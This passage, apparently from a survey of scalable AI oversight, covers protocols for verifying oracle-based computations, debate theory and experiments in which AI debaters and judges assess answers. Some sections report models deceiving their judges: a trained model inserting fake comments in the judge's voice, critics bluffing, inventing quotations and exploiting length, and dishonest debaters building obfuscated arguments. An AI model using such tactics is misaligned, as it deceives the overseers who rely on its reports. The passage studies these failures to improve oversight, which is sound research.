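Lawyers don't answer at random. They usually give similar answers to similar questions, and a clever method might exploit that. The theorem rules out fast methods that work without any assumption about the oracle or the computation, so anyone who wants fast checking has to state their assumptions.

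### Ways round the impossibility

Chen and colleagues assume that the computation is robust. Spot checks alone aren't enough even then, because Alice could invent each answer after hearing which one Judy wants to see. One of their protocols prevents this as follows:

1. Alice runs the whole computation and records every question to the oracle along with its answer.
2. She sends Judy a fingerprint of the record, a short string that she can't later match to a different record.
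3. She proves that a record with this fingerprint leads to the output she claims. This step doesn't involve the oracle, so existing cryptographic methods can handle it.
4. Judy picks $2/\varepsilon$ entries at random, and Alice reveals them.
5. Judy puts those questions to the oracle herself and rejects if any answer differs.

If the output is wrong, more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the recorded answers are wrong, so the probability that every check misses them is at most $1/e^2$, or about 14%. Judy can make this probability as small as she likes by repeating the procedure. The fingerprint is secure only if Alice's computing time is limited. Another version works without this limit, but Judy has to do more work, especially if many questions depend on earlier answers.

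The honest Alice in this protocol puts every question to the oracle. If the oracle is a busy lawyer, that defeats the purpose, so in practice an AI model would presumably have to predict the lawyer's answers. A model that predicts correctly 99% of the time would fail at least one of 29 checks about a quarter of the time, even when its conclusion is right. Judy would need to allow a few mismatches and run more checks to compensate.

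Chen and colleagues also consider oracles that are themselves polynomials of low degree. Judy then needs only one query, because a lie would give the wrong value at almost every point. Any database can be turned into such a polynomial, but the random point Judy tests usually won't correspond to an entry, so she needs a trustworthy source for the value there. It is hard to see how this could work for human judgment, since nobody can ask a lawyer about a point between two passages.

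In October 2026 Guan and colleagues proposed that, instead of using the fingerprint, Judy save the AI model's state just after it has worked out its record, and restore that state before each question. She couldn't do this to a person. The model answers each question with no trace of the others, so it can't adjust one answer to fit another. It does no better than if it had written out the entire record in advance.

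This still requires a robust computation, and the model must have no memory outside the part that Judy restores. Guan and colleagues stress that the guarantee fails if a cheating model can use outside storage, so if an AI agent can write files or send messages, Judy would have to control those too. But the method needs no unproved cryptographic assumptions, which they consider an advantage partly because AI is bringing such assumptions under increasing scrutiny. They cite the AI results on the Exponential Time Hypothesis as an example. The method can also be faster. When they replaced the cryptography in an existing proof system for ordinary computations with rewinding, the prover ran about twice as fast.

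One test of rewinding used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The oracle was a small classifier that guesses a digit from six pixels and is right 59% of the time. The computation queried it on many random sets of six pixels from one image and returned whether a majority of the answers favoured a given digit. With 67 million sets, the verifier typically needed only 80 queries to push its chance of accepting a wrong result below one in a trillion. So few were enough because about 31% of the answers would have had to be wrong to change the result. By the formula for spot checks, the chance that 77 random checks would all miss those wrong answers is $0.69^{77}$, which is less than one in two trillion.

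For 67 million sets, the verifier took 12% as long as running the computation directly, and the prover took about 60 times as long. With only 256 sets, the verifier was about 7,000 times slower than direct computation. Each query in the experiment was just a table lookup, and the method would compare much better if queries took more computation.

The experiment shows that the method can be carried out, but not that this task requires it. Guan and colleagues point out that the verifier could have estimated the majority without a prover by sampling about 80 sets. They also chose images on which the majority was fairly clear. The method would be useful for computations that do something more complicated with the answers, but they haven't tested it on one.

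Chiesa and colleagues give up robustness and trust a signer instead. The oracle attaches a digital signature to each answer, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Alice proves that she holds a record of signed answers that leads to her output. To support a false output, she would have to forge a signature. Judy doesn't need to query the oracle, and the method works even for the program that reports odd or even. It assumes that the signer signs only genuine answers and keeps the key secret. It also relies on standard cryptographic hash functions, for which nobody can find two inputs with the same output.

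If the oracle is a person, that person has to sign every judgment, which probably limits how much human work the method can save in the oversight of AI. A model might predict a lawyer's opinion of a million documents well enough for Judy to need the lawyer for only 29 of them, but it can't predict the lawyer's signatures, so the lawyer would have to read all one million. Signed answers are better suited to databases, laboratory measurements and judgments that people would have made anyway.

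Signed test results may be most useful for privacy. Suppose Alice has designed a drug and wants to convince a business partner that the molecule passes certain tests, without revealing its structure. Chiesa and colleagues prove that no method can do this for every oracle, even if the partner has plenty of time. A cheating Alice could pick a random structure and pretend it had passed. The partner can catch her only by running a test on that structure, which requires learning the structure. Since the partner can't tell in advance whether Alice is cheating, the partner has to learn an honest Alice's structure too. If the test results are signed, the partner can check the signatures instead.

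All of these methods assume that Judy has a precise description of the computation but is too slow to carry it out. Chen and colleagues list tasks without such a description as an open problem, and this seems the most important gap. For the minimum wage, nobody has written down which judgments to collect or how to combine them into an answer, so Judy can't say what fraction of them would have to be wrong.

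### When the checker makes mistakes

Chen and colleagues treat human judgments as correct by definition, and their verifier is a program that never slips. Zhang and colleagues make the human the verifier and allow her to make mistakes. Let $q$ be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that Judy carries out correctly, and $c$ the lowest chance that she does carry it out correctly. A false claim then passes the check with probability at most

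$$\bar q = 1 - c(1-q).$$

For example, if a check catches half of all false claims, as Freivalds' test of a matrix product does, and Judy is 90% reliable, then $\bar q = 0.55$.

Judy keeps a score that starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies it by $1/\bar q$, here about 1.82, and one failed check ends the review with a rejection. If she wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a false claim, she accepts the claim when the score reaches $1/0.05 = 20$. Five passes bring the score to 19.9, so she needs six.

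Zhang and colleagues prove two guarantees for this rule. The first is that Judy accepts a false claim with probability at most 5%, however Alice adapts her answers. The score behaves like the money of a gambler who stakes everything on each round of a game that is at best fair. If that gambler starts with $1, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%.

The second guarantee is that Judy accepts a true claim with probability at least $(ac)^n$, provided the review has room for all $n$ checks she needs. Here $a$ is the lowest chance that an honest Alice answers a question adequately. Even if Alice always answers adequately, a Judy who is 90% reliable on each check might accept only $0.9^6$, or 53%, of true claims after six checks, and 35% after ten. To accept 90% of true claims over ten checks, she would have to be about 99% reliable on each.

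Judy could reject fewer true claims by repeating any check that fails and rejecting only if it fails again. If her slips are independent, a true claim fails a given check with probability 1% instead of 10%. When a check ought to expose a false claim, she misses it 19% of the time instead of 10%, which raises $\bar q$ from 0.55 to 0.595. Six checks still keep false acceptances below 5%, and she accepts 94% of true claims instead of 53%. Repeating a check won't help if a true claim failed it because Judy misunderstood something, since she would probably misunderstand it again.

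When time is short, Judy may have to choose between one thorough check and several small ones. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways of checking the product of two 20-by-20 matrices with the same total effort. They aim to accept at most 5% of false claims and reject at most 10% of true ones:

| | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the matrices once | 6.2% | 93.8% |
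| Five runs of Freivalds' test | 3.3% | 91.1% |

If Judy multiplied without error, she would know whether the claim is true, but she might make a mistake somewhere in the 15,600 operations, and the bound assumes that every mistake leads her to accept a false claim. The five small checks meet both targets because a false claim has to pass all of them. Four checks would accept too many false claims, and six or more would reject too many true ones.

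The comparison also depends on how mentally demanding each task is, which Zhang and colleagues assumed. If multiplying were half as demanding as they assumed, it would meet both targets and do better on true claims. In general, splitting a check helps only if the pieces are enough easier than the whole to make up for Judy having less effort to spend on each and more chances to make a mistake.

Questioning doesn't help if each check provides too little evidence. For a conference schedule with 100 requirements, if Judy is 90% reliable, she would need 332 random checks to reach a score of 20, and a true claim would almost never pass that many. If she spent 80% of her questions following up on things that looked suspicious, she would need 1,663. The follow-up questions might well find a conflict, but passing them adds nothing to the guaranteed evidence, because Alice may have steered Judy towards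 the parts of the schedule that are fine. Judy would do better to check all 100 requirements once.

The number $c$ is the hardest part to justify. It has to hold even if Alice chooses accurate answers that make the check as confusing as possible, so an average success rate from an experiment wouldn't establish it. Nobody has yet tested the model with human checkers.

Zhang and colleagues did run simulations in which one AI model defended an answer and another, usually weaker, model questioned it and gave a verdict. The questioning model decided for itself what to ask and kept no score, so these results don't test the guarantees. They do show how well free-form questioning can separate right answers from wrong ones. This table gives the share of first answers that the questioner accepted without any change:

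| Defender and questioner | Test | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 15% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 4% | 54% |
| Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 32% | 25% |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 37% | 73% |

The questioners did fairly well on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, though they accepted no more than two-thirds of the right answers. In a third pair, the defender, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave only eight wrong first answers, too few to say much about. On 513 questions from the harder Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, so its approval was no evidence that an answer was right.

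Zhang and colleagues also gave Sonnet the right answers to the GPQA questions and told it to defend wrong ones. Haiku accepted 6% of these wrong answers, or 9% when Sonnet was also told that its questioner was a smaller model and to keep up a convincing defence, a difference that could easily be chance. Haiku had accepted 15% of Sonnet's honest mistakes on the same test, though that was only 7 out of 47. Honest mistakes may be harder to catch because they tend to fall on hard questions, which Haiku is also likely to struggle with. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues suggest that on Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check the difficult claims and challenged only the ones it partly understood.

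## Does a second expert who argues back make judging easier?

When Judy questions Alice alone, she has to find the weak point in Alice's claim herself, and she may not know enough to recognize it. A second expert, Bob, could look for it instead. He knows as much as Alice, and if he benefits from exposing her mistakes, he has a reason to search hard.

In 2018 Irving and colleagues proposed training AI models this way and called the procedure debate. Two models see a question, and each chooses its own answer, so both may give the same one. They take turns making short statements, and a judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Training then rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. The proposal depends on the claim that, in such debates, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

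### One path through a tree of arguments

Suppose Judy asks where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that Judy's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. Neither mentions beaches or prices. Everything they could have said forms a tree that branches at each turn into the possible replies. Judy hears only one path through this tree, out of a million if there are ten possible replies at each of six turns.

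Judy can learn something about the other paths from this one because Alice and Bob both helped to choose it. If expedited service really took two months, Alice would have said so. If Bali had a worse problem than the passport, she would have raised that instead. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. An amateur can't tell whether a professional's move is good, but she can count the score at the end, and she knows that the opponent could have punished a bad move. These inferences depend on how well the players search. If Alice simply didn't think of Bali's worst problem, Judy can't infer anything from her failure to mention it.

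Counting primes shows how much work a debate can save. Suppose Alice says there are 78,499 prime numbers below one million, which is one too many. She has to say how many lie below 500,000 and how many above. The two counts must add up to her total, so at least one is wrong, and Bob picks a wrong one. Alice splits that half in the same way, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. Judy needs only a few additions and one test of whether that number is prime, while counting the primes herself would have taken up to a million tests.

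Irving and colleagues also tried debate on images of handwritten digits. Their judge was a classifier like the one in the rewinding experiment, and it named the right digit 59% of the time from six random pixels. When an honest debater and a liar, who both saw the whole image, took turns choosing the pixels, the judge was right 74% of the time. When the liar also had to name a false digit in advance and the judge chose between the two debaters' digits, the honest debater won 89% of the time. The 89% isn't quite comparable with the 59%, since the judge had two options instead of ten.

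### What DEBATE = PSPACE means

The theorem behind the proposal replaces Judy with a program $H$ that runs in polynomial time and ends each debate with a yes or a no. Alice wants a yes to the question $q$ and Bob wants a no. If both play perfectly, Alice wins exactly when

$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1.$$

Alice has an opening statement $x_0$ such that, whatever Bob replies ($x_1$), she has an answer ($x_2$), and so on until $H$ says yes.

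If only Alice speaks, the judge can settle the questions in NP, with her statement as the certificate. A single reply from Bob helps with negative claims. When Alice says that no 300 Facebook users are all friends with each other, Bob can refute her by naming 300 who are. If he plays perfectly and still can't, she is right. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debates can settle all the questions in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory.

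By Shamir's theorem, a single expert can prove the same claims, so adding Bob doesn't widen the range of claims that can be proved. Bob helps when an argument relies on human judgments, such as a lawyer's opinions, which Shamir's method can't handle. In a debate, he only has to say which opinion Alice has misreported.

Bob may not take up much of Judy's time either. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures her effort by how many places in the transcript she has to look at. For every question that a debate can settle in polynomial time, looking at a number of places proportional to $\log n$ is enough, where $n$ is the length of the question. For a question a million bits long, $\log_2 n$ is about 20.

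The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, even where this takes exponential time, and that the judge never misjudges the exchange. It doesn't show whether training would produce such debaters. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy. One of their worries was belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. Bob could lose while defending a true statement because Judy finds it implausible.

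### Honest experts with limited time

Perfect play is the least realistic of these assumptions. If refuting a lie takes more computing than any real model has, the lie stands. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, therefore require that the honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of computing, even against an opponent who has no limit. Their basic protocol is short:

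1. Alice writes out the whole computation step by step, including her predictions of the human judgments it relies on.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. Judy checks that step, which takes at most one human judgment. Alice wins if the step is right, and Bob wins if it isn't.

A second expert who argues back solves the problem of the odd-or-even program from the previous section, where one false answer among a million reverses the result and spot checks almost never find it. If Bob also knows the answers, he can point out the false one, and Judy can confirm that it is false with a single question.

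The number of human judgments stays fixed however long the computation is. If the task takes $T$ steps, the honest debater needs roughly $T \log T$ steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cover judgments on which people differ. For example, Alice might predict that 70% of lawyers would approve a passage. If Bob disputes the number, Judy asks enough lawyers to estimate the actual share. The researchers wrote this version of the theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

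The drawback is that Alice has to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. As *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out, a model may have learned efficient shortcuts during training, and an argument that avoids them might be as long as all the text the model learned from. Alice would write much less if she gave a short version in her own terms and expanded only the step that Bob disputes. If the short version has 1,000 steps, and each would expand into 1,000 steps that Judy could follow, Alice writes 2,000 steps instead of a million. But this works only if Bob knows which of the first 1,000 steps to dispute.

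### Flaws that nobody can locate

*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes debates between people about physics problems, with one honest and one dishonest debater. Barnes and Christiano found rules against several dishonest tactics. For instance, a debater could use an ambiguous phrase and later claim to have meant whatever was convenient. To prevent this with AI models, they would save a copy of the model when it makes a statement and let the opponent question the copy, which doesn't know how the debate has gone since. They found no rule against obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments for a wrong answer in which neither debater can locate the mistake.

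Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits that is the product of two primes. Fast tests show that it isn't prime, but they don't reveal the factors, and nobody has found them. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime, and argues as follows:

- RSA-2048 has no prime factor below some number $X$.
- It has no larger prime factor either, apart from itself.

Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false. He can't be sure which without knowing something about where the factors are, and if he could always tell, he could factor the number. So he guesses, Alice splits the range he picked into two, and he has to guess again. After twenty rounds, he has picked one of about a million possible ranges, at most two of which contain a factor. Each range is still far too large to search.

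Barnes and Christiano think a judge could see through this argument, because Bob can explain that factoring is hard and that his failure to find a factor means little. The arguments in the physics debates were harder to see through. To produce one, the dishonest debater can look for a claim that supports his answer, sounds like something an honest debater would say, and has about an even chance of being true if his answer is wrong. He argues from that claim, defends it with another chosen the same way, and so on. If his answer is wrong, he soon has several false claims to build on, and he can't tell which they are any better than his opponent can.

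Judy then sees a long argument in which one debater calls every step almost certain, and the other says there must be a mistake somewhere but can't say where. She would see the same thing if the argument were right and the objector dishonest. In one partly written-out honest argument with about 30 steps, the largest disagreement over any final step was between roughly 100% and 96%. If an argument needs all of its 30 independent steps to hold, and each is 96% certain, the chance that it holds is 29%. At 99.9% each, the chance is 97%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably too much to ask.

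They conclude that debate can support an argument only if checking steps at random would turn up a flaw. The argument must be either short or robust in the sense of the previous section, meaning that its conclusion can be wrong only if many steps are. They doubt that many important decisions can rest on such arguments. An expert's 90% confidence is often justified by long experience that she couldn't turn into a chain of steps a layperson can check.

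### Letting Bob admit that he doesn't know

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, stop asking Bob to find the flaw. He only has to say how likely each part of Alice's argument is to be true:

1. Alice states her answer, and Bob gives the probability that the claim in question is true.
2. Alice breaks the claim into a few subclaims, and Bob gives probabilities for those too.
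3. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the claim was too high or too low, and earns or loses points depending on how it compares with what his probabilities for the subclaims imply.
4. She picks one subclaim, and they repeat the process with it.
5. In the last round, Judy judges a small claim directly, and the points depend on her verdict instead.

To see why this defuses the argument about RSA-2048, suppose that Alice splits the numbers into ten ranges and that one of them contains a factor. Neither debater knows which. Bob says that each range is 90% likely to contain none. Suppose, to keep the example simple, that Judy can now look up the truth about any one range. If Alice picks a range at random and says that Bob's number is too low, she gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points once, so on average she gains

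$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.$$

She also gains nothing by saying that Bob's number is too high. She could gain only if she knew more than Bob about where the factor is.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities good enough to keep Alice's average profit from false claims small, using a limited multiple of her computing. Alice, if she is right, must be able to win as well, and for this they need an assumption. Suppose each subclaim's correct answer changes with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The argument is $\rho$-stable if its conclusion then changes with probability at most

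$$\rho\,\varepsilon.$$

They give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so $\rho = 4$.

An argument in which each of 100 steps must hold is much less stable, with $\rho = 100$. Bob can say that exactly one step is wrong and that it could be any of them, so he rates each step 99% likely and the conclusion certainly false. If all the steps are true, his rating for each is off by only one percentage point, and Alice can't gain much by attacking it. The procedure therefore rejects some true claims whose only known arguments are fragile, although it protects Judy from false claims even without stability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that mathematical subclaims, which are usually this fragile, could come with proofs in Lean, while debate handles claims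 that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence.

The gain from stability can be large. If arguments split into ten subclaims at each of three levels, a Bob who picks subclaims at random finds a single hidden flaw once in $10^3 = 1{,}000$ debates. With $\rho = 4$, the new procedure gives a useful training signal after on the order of $4^3 = 64$ debates. But Bob's computing budget in the proof grows in proportion to $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims, and $2^{3q}$ is about a billion when $q = 10$. A real model might well need far less, but nobody knows yet, since Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave experiments to future work.

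Their other assumptions are also substantial. An honest Alice must know the answer to every subclaim she might have to defend, and Judy's verdicts at the bottom of the debate must be right. The guarantee concerns average rewards over many questions, so Judy can't use it to decide whether to believe the winner of a particular debate. The first version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. Three researchers found the error, repaired the definition and became co-authors of the July 2026 revision.

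### When the experts have read something the judge hasn't

The theorems assume that the judge gets the last small step right. Experiments can test whether real judges do, but the early results seem to contradict each other.

Most of the early experiments used QuALITY, which consists of multiple-choice questions about long passages. The debaters had read the passage, and the judge had limited access to it or none. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave people arguments for a right and a wrong answer, in one or two rounds. The judges did no better with the arguments than without them. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues held longer debates between skilled human debaters about passages the judge couldn't read, and judges did better with debate than with consultancy. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong AI models also helped weaker judges who couldn't read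 the passages, and helped more as the debaters became more persuasive.

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an answer and the judge can usually ask questions. In these experiments, the expert had to argue for a wrong answer half the time. According to Zhang and colleagues, Michael and colleagues found that many of the judges' mistakes arose because the expert obscured the relevant evidence. A second expert can prevent this by quoting the passage that contains it.

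Also in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues added tasks in mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate still tended to beat consultancy, but it didn't consistently beat a judge who answered without help. A consultant who lies half the time can leave the judge less accurate than she would be alone, so debate may beat consultancy only because it misleads her less.

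The largest experiment with human judges and disputed facts shows how much depends on this baseline. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. Half of the 68 judges had mainstream views about the pandemic and half had sceptical ones. The AI model GPT-4o argued from sources the researchers gave it. In debates, two copies argued for opposite verdicts over three rounds, and the judge could question both. In consultancies, one copy argued for a randomly chosen verdict. The experiment included 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

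The judges' accuracy rose from 63% before a debate to 70% after it. With a consultant, it fell from 61% to 60%. Final accuracy was higher with debate than with a consultant, by 15 percentage points for mainstream judges and 5 points for sceptical ones, though the smaller difference could be chance. Before hearing any arguments, the two groups had been about equally accurate.

According to the counts that Rahman and colleagues published, judges were right in 84% of the 218 sessions with a consultant who argued for the right verdict, and in 37% of the 230 sessions with one who argued for the wrong verdict. With a debate, they were right 70% of the time. If judges reacted the same way to a consultant who was right more than about 70% of the time, they would do better with him than with a debate. So Judy may not need Bob if she has good reason to think that Alice is usually right. But for claim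 (c), where the expert may want to deceive her, the comparison that matters is how often experts prevailed when they argued for the wrong verdict. Consultants did so 63% of the time, and debaters 30%.

### When the judge can see everything

If Judy can't read a passage, Bob helps her by quoting the right sentence. If she already has everything in front of her, he has to notice something she missed and can confirm once he points it out. This difference explains much of the disagreement between the experiments. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage, so some of the earlier gains probably came from retrieving evidence.

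Researchers tested debate on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require working out a rule from a few coloured grids. A strong model proposed an answer, and a second copy of it, the critic, agreed or disagreed and gave reasons. A weaker model saw the problem, the answer and the arguments, and decided whether the answer was right. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the strong model defended its own answer without a critic. Neither model had to argue for something it judged false, which makes this a fairer baseline than a consultant who lies half the time.

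This table gives the gain from debate over consultancy in percentage points of macro-F1, which averages how well the judge recognizes right answers and how well it recognizes wrong ones. The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts for which the judge had checked something instead of summarizing what it had read.

| Expert and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
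|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate clearly helped in the first three pairs. In the last two, the differences were small and could be chance. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions. Where debate helped, it mainly reduced the share of wrong answers that judges accepted, by 7 to 10 percentage points. They rejected about as many right answers as before.

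In all five pairs, the strong model was better at checking answers than at producing them. Claim (a), that checking is easier than producing, therefore held throughout, but it didn't predict where debate would help. Debate helped where the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and where the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the last two pairs, the critic was hardly better than the judge, and the judge mostly stopped checking once it had a critic. With only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues present this explanation as a hypothesis.

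In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe a debate in which a critic helped the judge reject a wrong program. The task was to build a tree with $n$ nodes for which certain sizes add up to $s$. The program treated this as possible whenever $s$ was at least $n$, but the smallest possible sum is $2n - 1$. Without a critic, the judge worked through the examples supplied with the problem and accepted the program. The critic gave the judge the correct minimum and a test case, $n = 3$ and $s = 3$, which is impossible because the sum must be at least 5. The judge rederived the minimum, traced the case and rejected the program.

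In a debate that failed, the critic correctly objected that a program gave a wrong result for $n = 0$. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, confidently rejected the objection without looking at the program. It wrote a table of checks in which the program handled $n = 0$ as a special case, but the program had no such special case and would have printed 4.

These experiments lend little support to the idea that debate works by following a path through a tree of arguments. When Elasky and colleagues removed everything after the critic's first statement, the verdicts stayed the same in 94% to 99% of cases for the three pairs that benefited, so one good objection accounted for nearly all of the benefit. Later rounds might matter more for arguments that take many steps to pin down, or for models trained to debate.

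Results are more mixed when the experts argue about facts on unfamiliar topics. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten scientific and technical topics that few people know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one, in three turns of at most 100 words each. The copies knew much more than the judges but had no hidden text to draw on. About half the judges began with a false general belief about the topic.

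After reading a debate, people were right 58% of the time, up from 41% before. With a consultant, they went from 51% to 49%. The improvement with debate is evidence that it can correct mistaken beliefs, but 58% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also started ten points lower, so comparing the gains probably overstates debate's advantage. With roughly a hundred judges per condition, the nine-point gap between the final scores could be due to chance.

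Combining several judges looked more promising. Carro and colleagues pooled the votes of small groups, giving confident judges more weight, and group accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Discussing the debate added nothing to what people had gained from reading it.

Among AI judges, reading debates raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90% and lowered that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 85% to 79%, though the fall could be chance. The much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. The larger models already answered most questions correctly without a debate, so a debate mainly gave them a well-argued case for a false answer. Gemma seems to have been unable to tell the true case from the false one, and so to have abandoned correct answers it would otherwise have given.

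### Training models to win

All the experiments so far used models that hadn't been trained to win debates. But Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method, and a model that tries thousands of times to convince the same judge will discover the judge's weaknesses.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this with competition-style mathematics problems. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to convince a smaller judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, that its answers were right. The judge never saw the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure the results. Without an opponent, the model learned to deceive the judge by inserting comments in the judge's voice. By 30% of the way through training, it did so in about 90% of its solutions. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500,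 and accuracy peaked and then fell while the rewards kept rising.

In the debate version, the same model also played Bob, who wrote a short critique and earned a reward when the judge rejected Alice's answer. The judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer, and accuracy didn't collapse. It peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when training rewarded correct answers directly. Bob raised the peak only slightly, but the stability is more valuable, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so don't know when to stop training.

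In early trials without a word limit, Bob also exploited the judge's preference for length. His critiques grew longer and longer, and he won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably teaches players to deceive the judge unless the rules restrict them. They limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which also leaves Bob less room to explain a subtle mistake. When they weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before its verdict, Bob invented quotations and bluffed, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply made up for much of the judge's weakness, bringing the model's accuracy close to what it had reached with the stronger judge and no reply.

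Part of the trouble is that Bob earns more in this version whenever the judge rejects Alice's answer, so if she is right, he can gain only by misleading the judge. In the original proposal he could agree with her. The researchers had also tried instructing him to confirm correct solutions, but after enough training he attacked them anyway. In another 2026 experiment, Wells and colleagues trained debaters on easier mathematics problems. Accuracy rose there too, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

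*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) describes a related theoretical difficulty. If one expert is always right, a critic who must oppose her loses every round whatever he does. A critic who cares only about his worst-case losses therefore has no reason to look for mistakes, so debaters who minimize those losses can leave the judge with many wrong verdicts. In the same example, the judge reaches few wrong verdicts if the debaters instead minimize regret, meaning the losses that a better strategy would have avoided.

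Very weak judges may do better if the experts try to resolve their disagreement instead of debating. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI consultants worked through their disagreement step by step, and the judge then assessed the result. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the consultants, the weakest judges did 6.3% better on average than with debate, but the two stronger groups did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The stronger judges could probably learn from hearing the experts argue, while the weakest found it easier to follow an agreement built up in small steps.

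## Can experts build an argument together that an outsider can check in parts?

When two experts, Alice and Bob, talk through a disagreement, Judy gets one conclusion and a long transcript. They could also build a claim tree for her to inspect. Alice writes down her main claim, the subclaims that support it and the evidence for each. Bob adds counterclaims and rebuttals wherever he disagrees. Judy then examines a few parts of the tree and relies on the experts for the rest.

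Checking an argument in parts works only if the outsider examines the right parts and her verdicts on them combine into the right verdict on the whole. Christiano proposes a betting scheme for choosing the parts.

### Betting on what Judy will believe

Suppose Alice and Bob can each win or lose $100 by betting on what Judy will think after hearing them out. If either refuses, Judy declares the case settled and saves her time. If both accept, she listens to them, and the one she sides with wins.

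Judy can learn more from the odds they accept. An expert who accepts 2:1 odds wins $100 if Judy sides with her and pays $200 if Judy doesn't, so the expert should accept only if she thinks her chance of winning is at least 2/3. If Alice and Bob both accept, at least one of them is overconfident, and Judy can profit by taking both bets. She pays $100 to the expert she sides with and collects $200 from the other. She earns $100 either way, so she has no financial reason to favour either expert.

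For tiny sums, both experts would accept terrible odds, because convincing Judy is worth something to them. Alice might risk ten cents to win one. Judy therefore keeps raising the stakes. If Alice and Bob come to accept nearly the same odds, she can stop and use those odds as the probability that she would be convinced. If they still disagree when her profit is large enough to pay for her time, she hears the argument.

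The same procedure applies to subclaims. Suppose Alice supports her case with a short summary of a study, and Bob offers a different one, that the study's analysis is so bad Judy should ignore it. They bet on which summary Judy would find more helpful. She either learns the odds or hears the dispute, which may rest on further subclaims with their own bets. She has to read each claim as she would have understood it at the start. If Bob writes that an algorithm is "efficient", he can't win by explaining later that this is a technical term for running in polynomial time.

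Christiano then replaces the dollars with attention points, each worth perhaps one minute of Judy's time. The initial supply reflects how long she is willing to spend on the whole question, and she hears a dispute if her profit in points exceeds the minutes it would take. An expert who runs out of points can't make any more claims, which should discourage experts from overwhelming her with bad ones.

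The stakes can't be too high, or luck will decide who runs out. After $N$ bets at even odds with a stake of $s$ points each, luck typically moves an expert's total by about $s\sqrt{N}$. To keep this below the size of the pool, Christiano suggests that a stake should be at most

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}$$

of the pool. With 100 similar claims and 600 points, that is 60 points per claim. Even this seems too high. An expert who wins each bet half the time would still have about a 32% chance of running out at some point during the 100 bets.

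The stakes on all 100 claims add up to 6,000 points, ten times the pool. Since the stake on a claim roughly reflects the time needed to judge it, Judy spends about a tenth of the time that judging them all would take. If the claims rest on subclaims that Alice and Bob also bet on, this reduction can multiply at each level.

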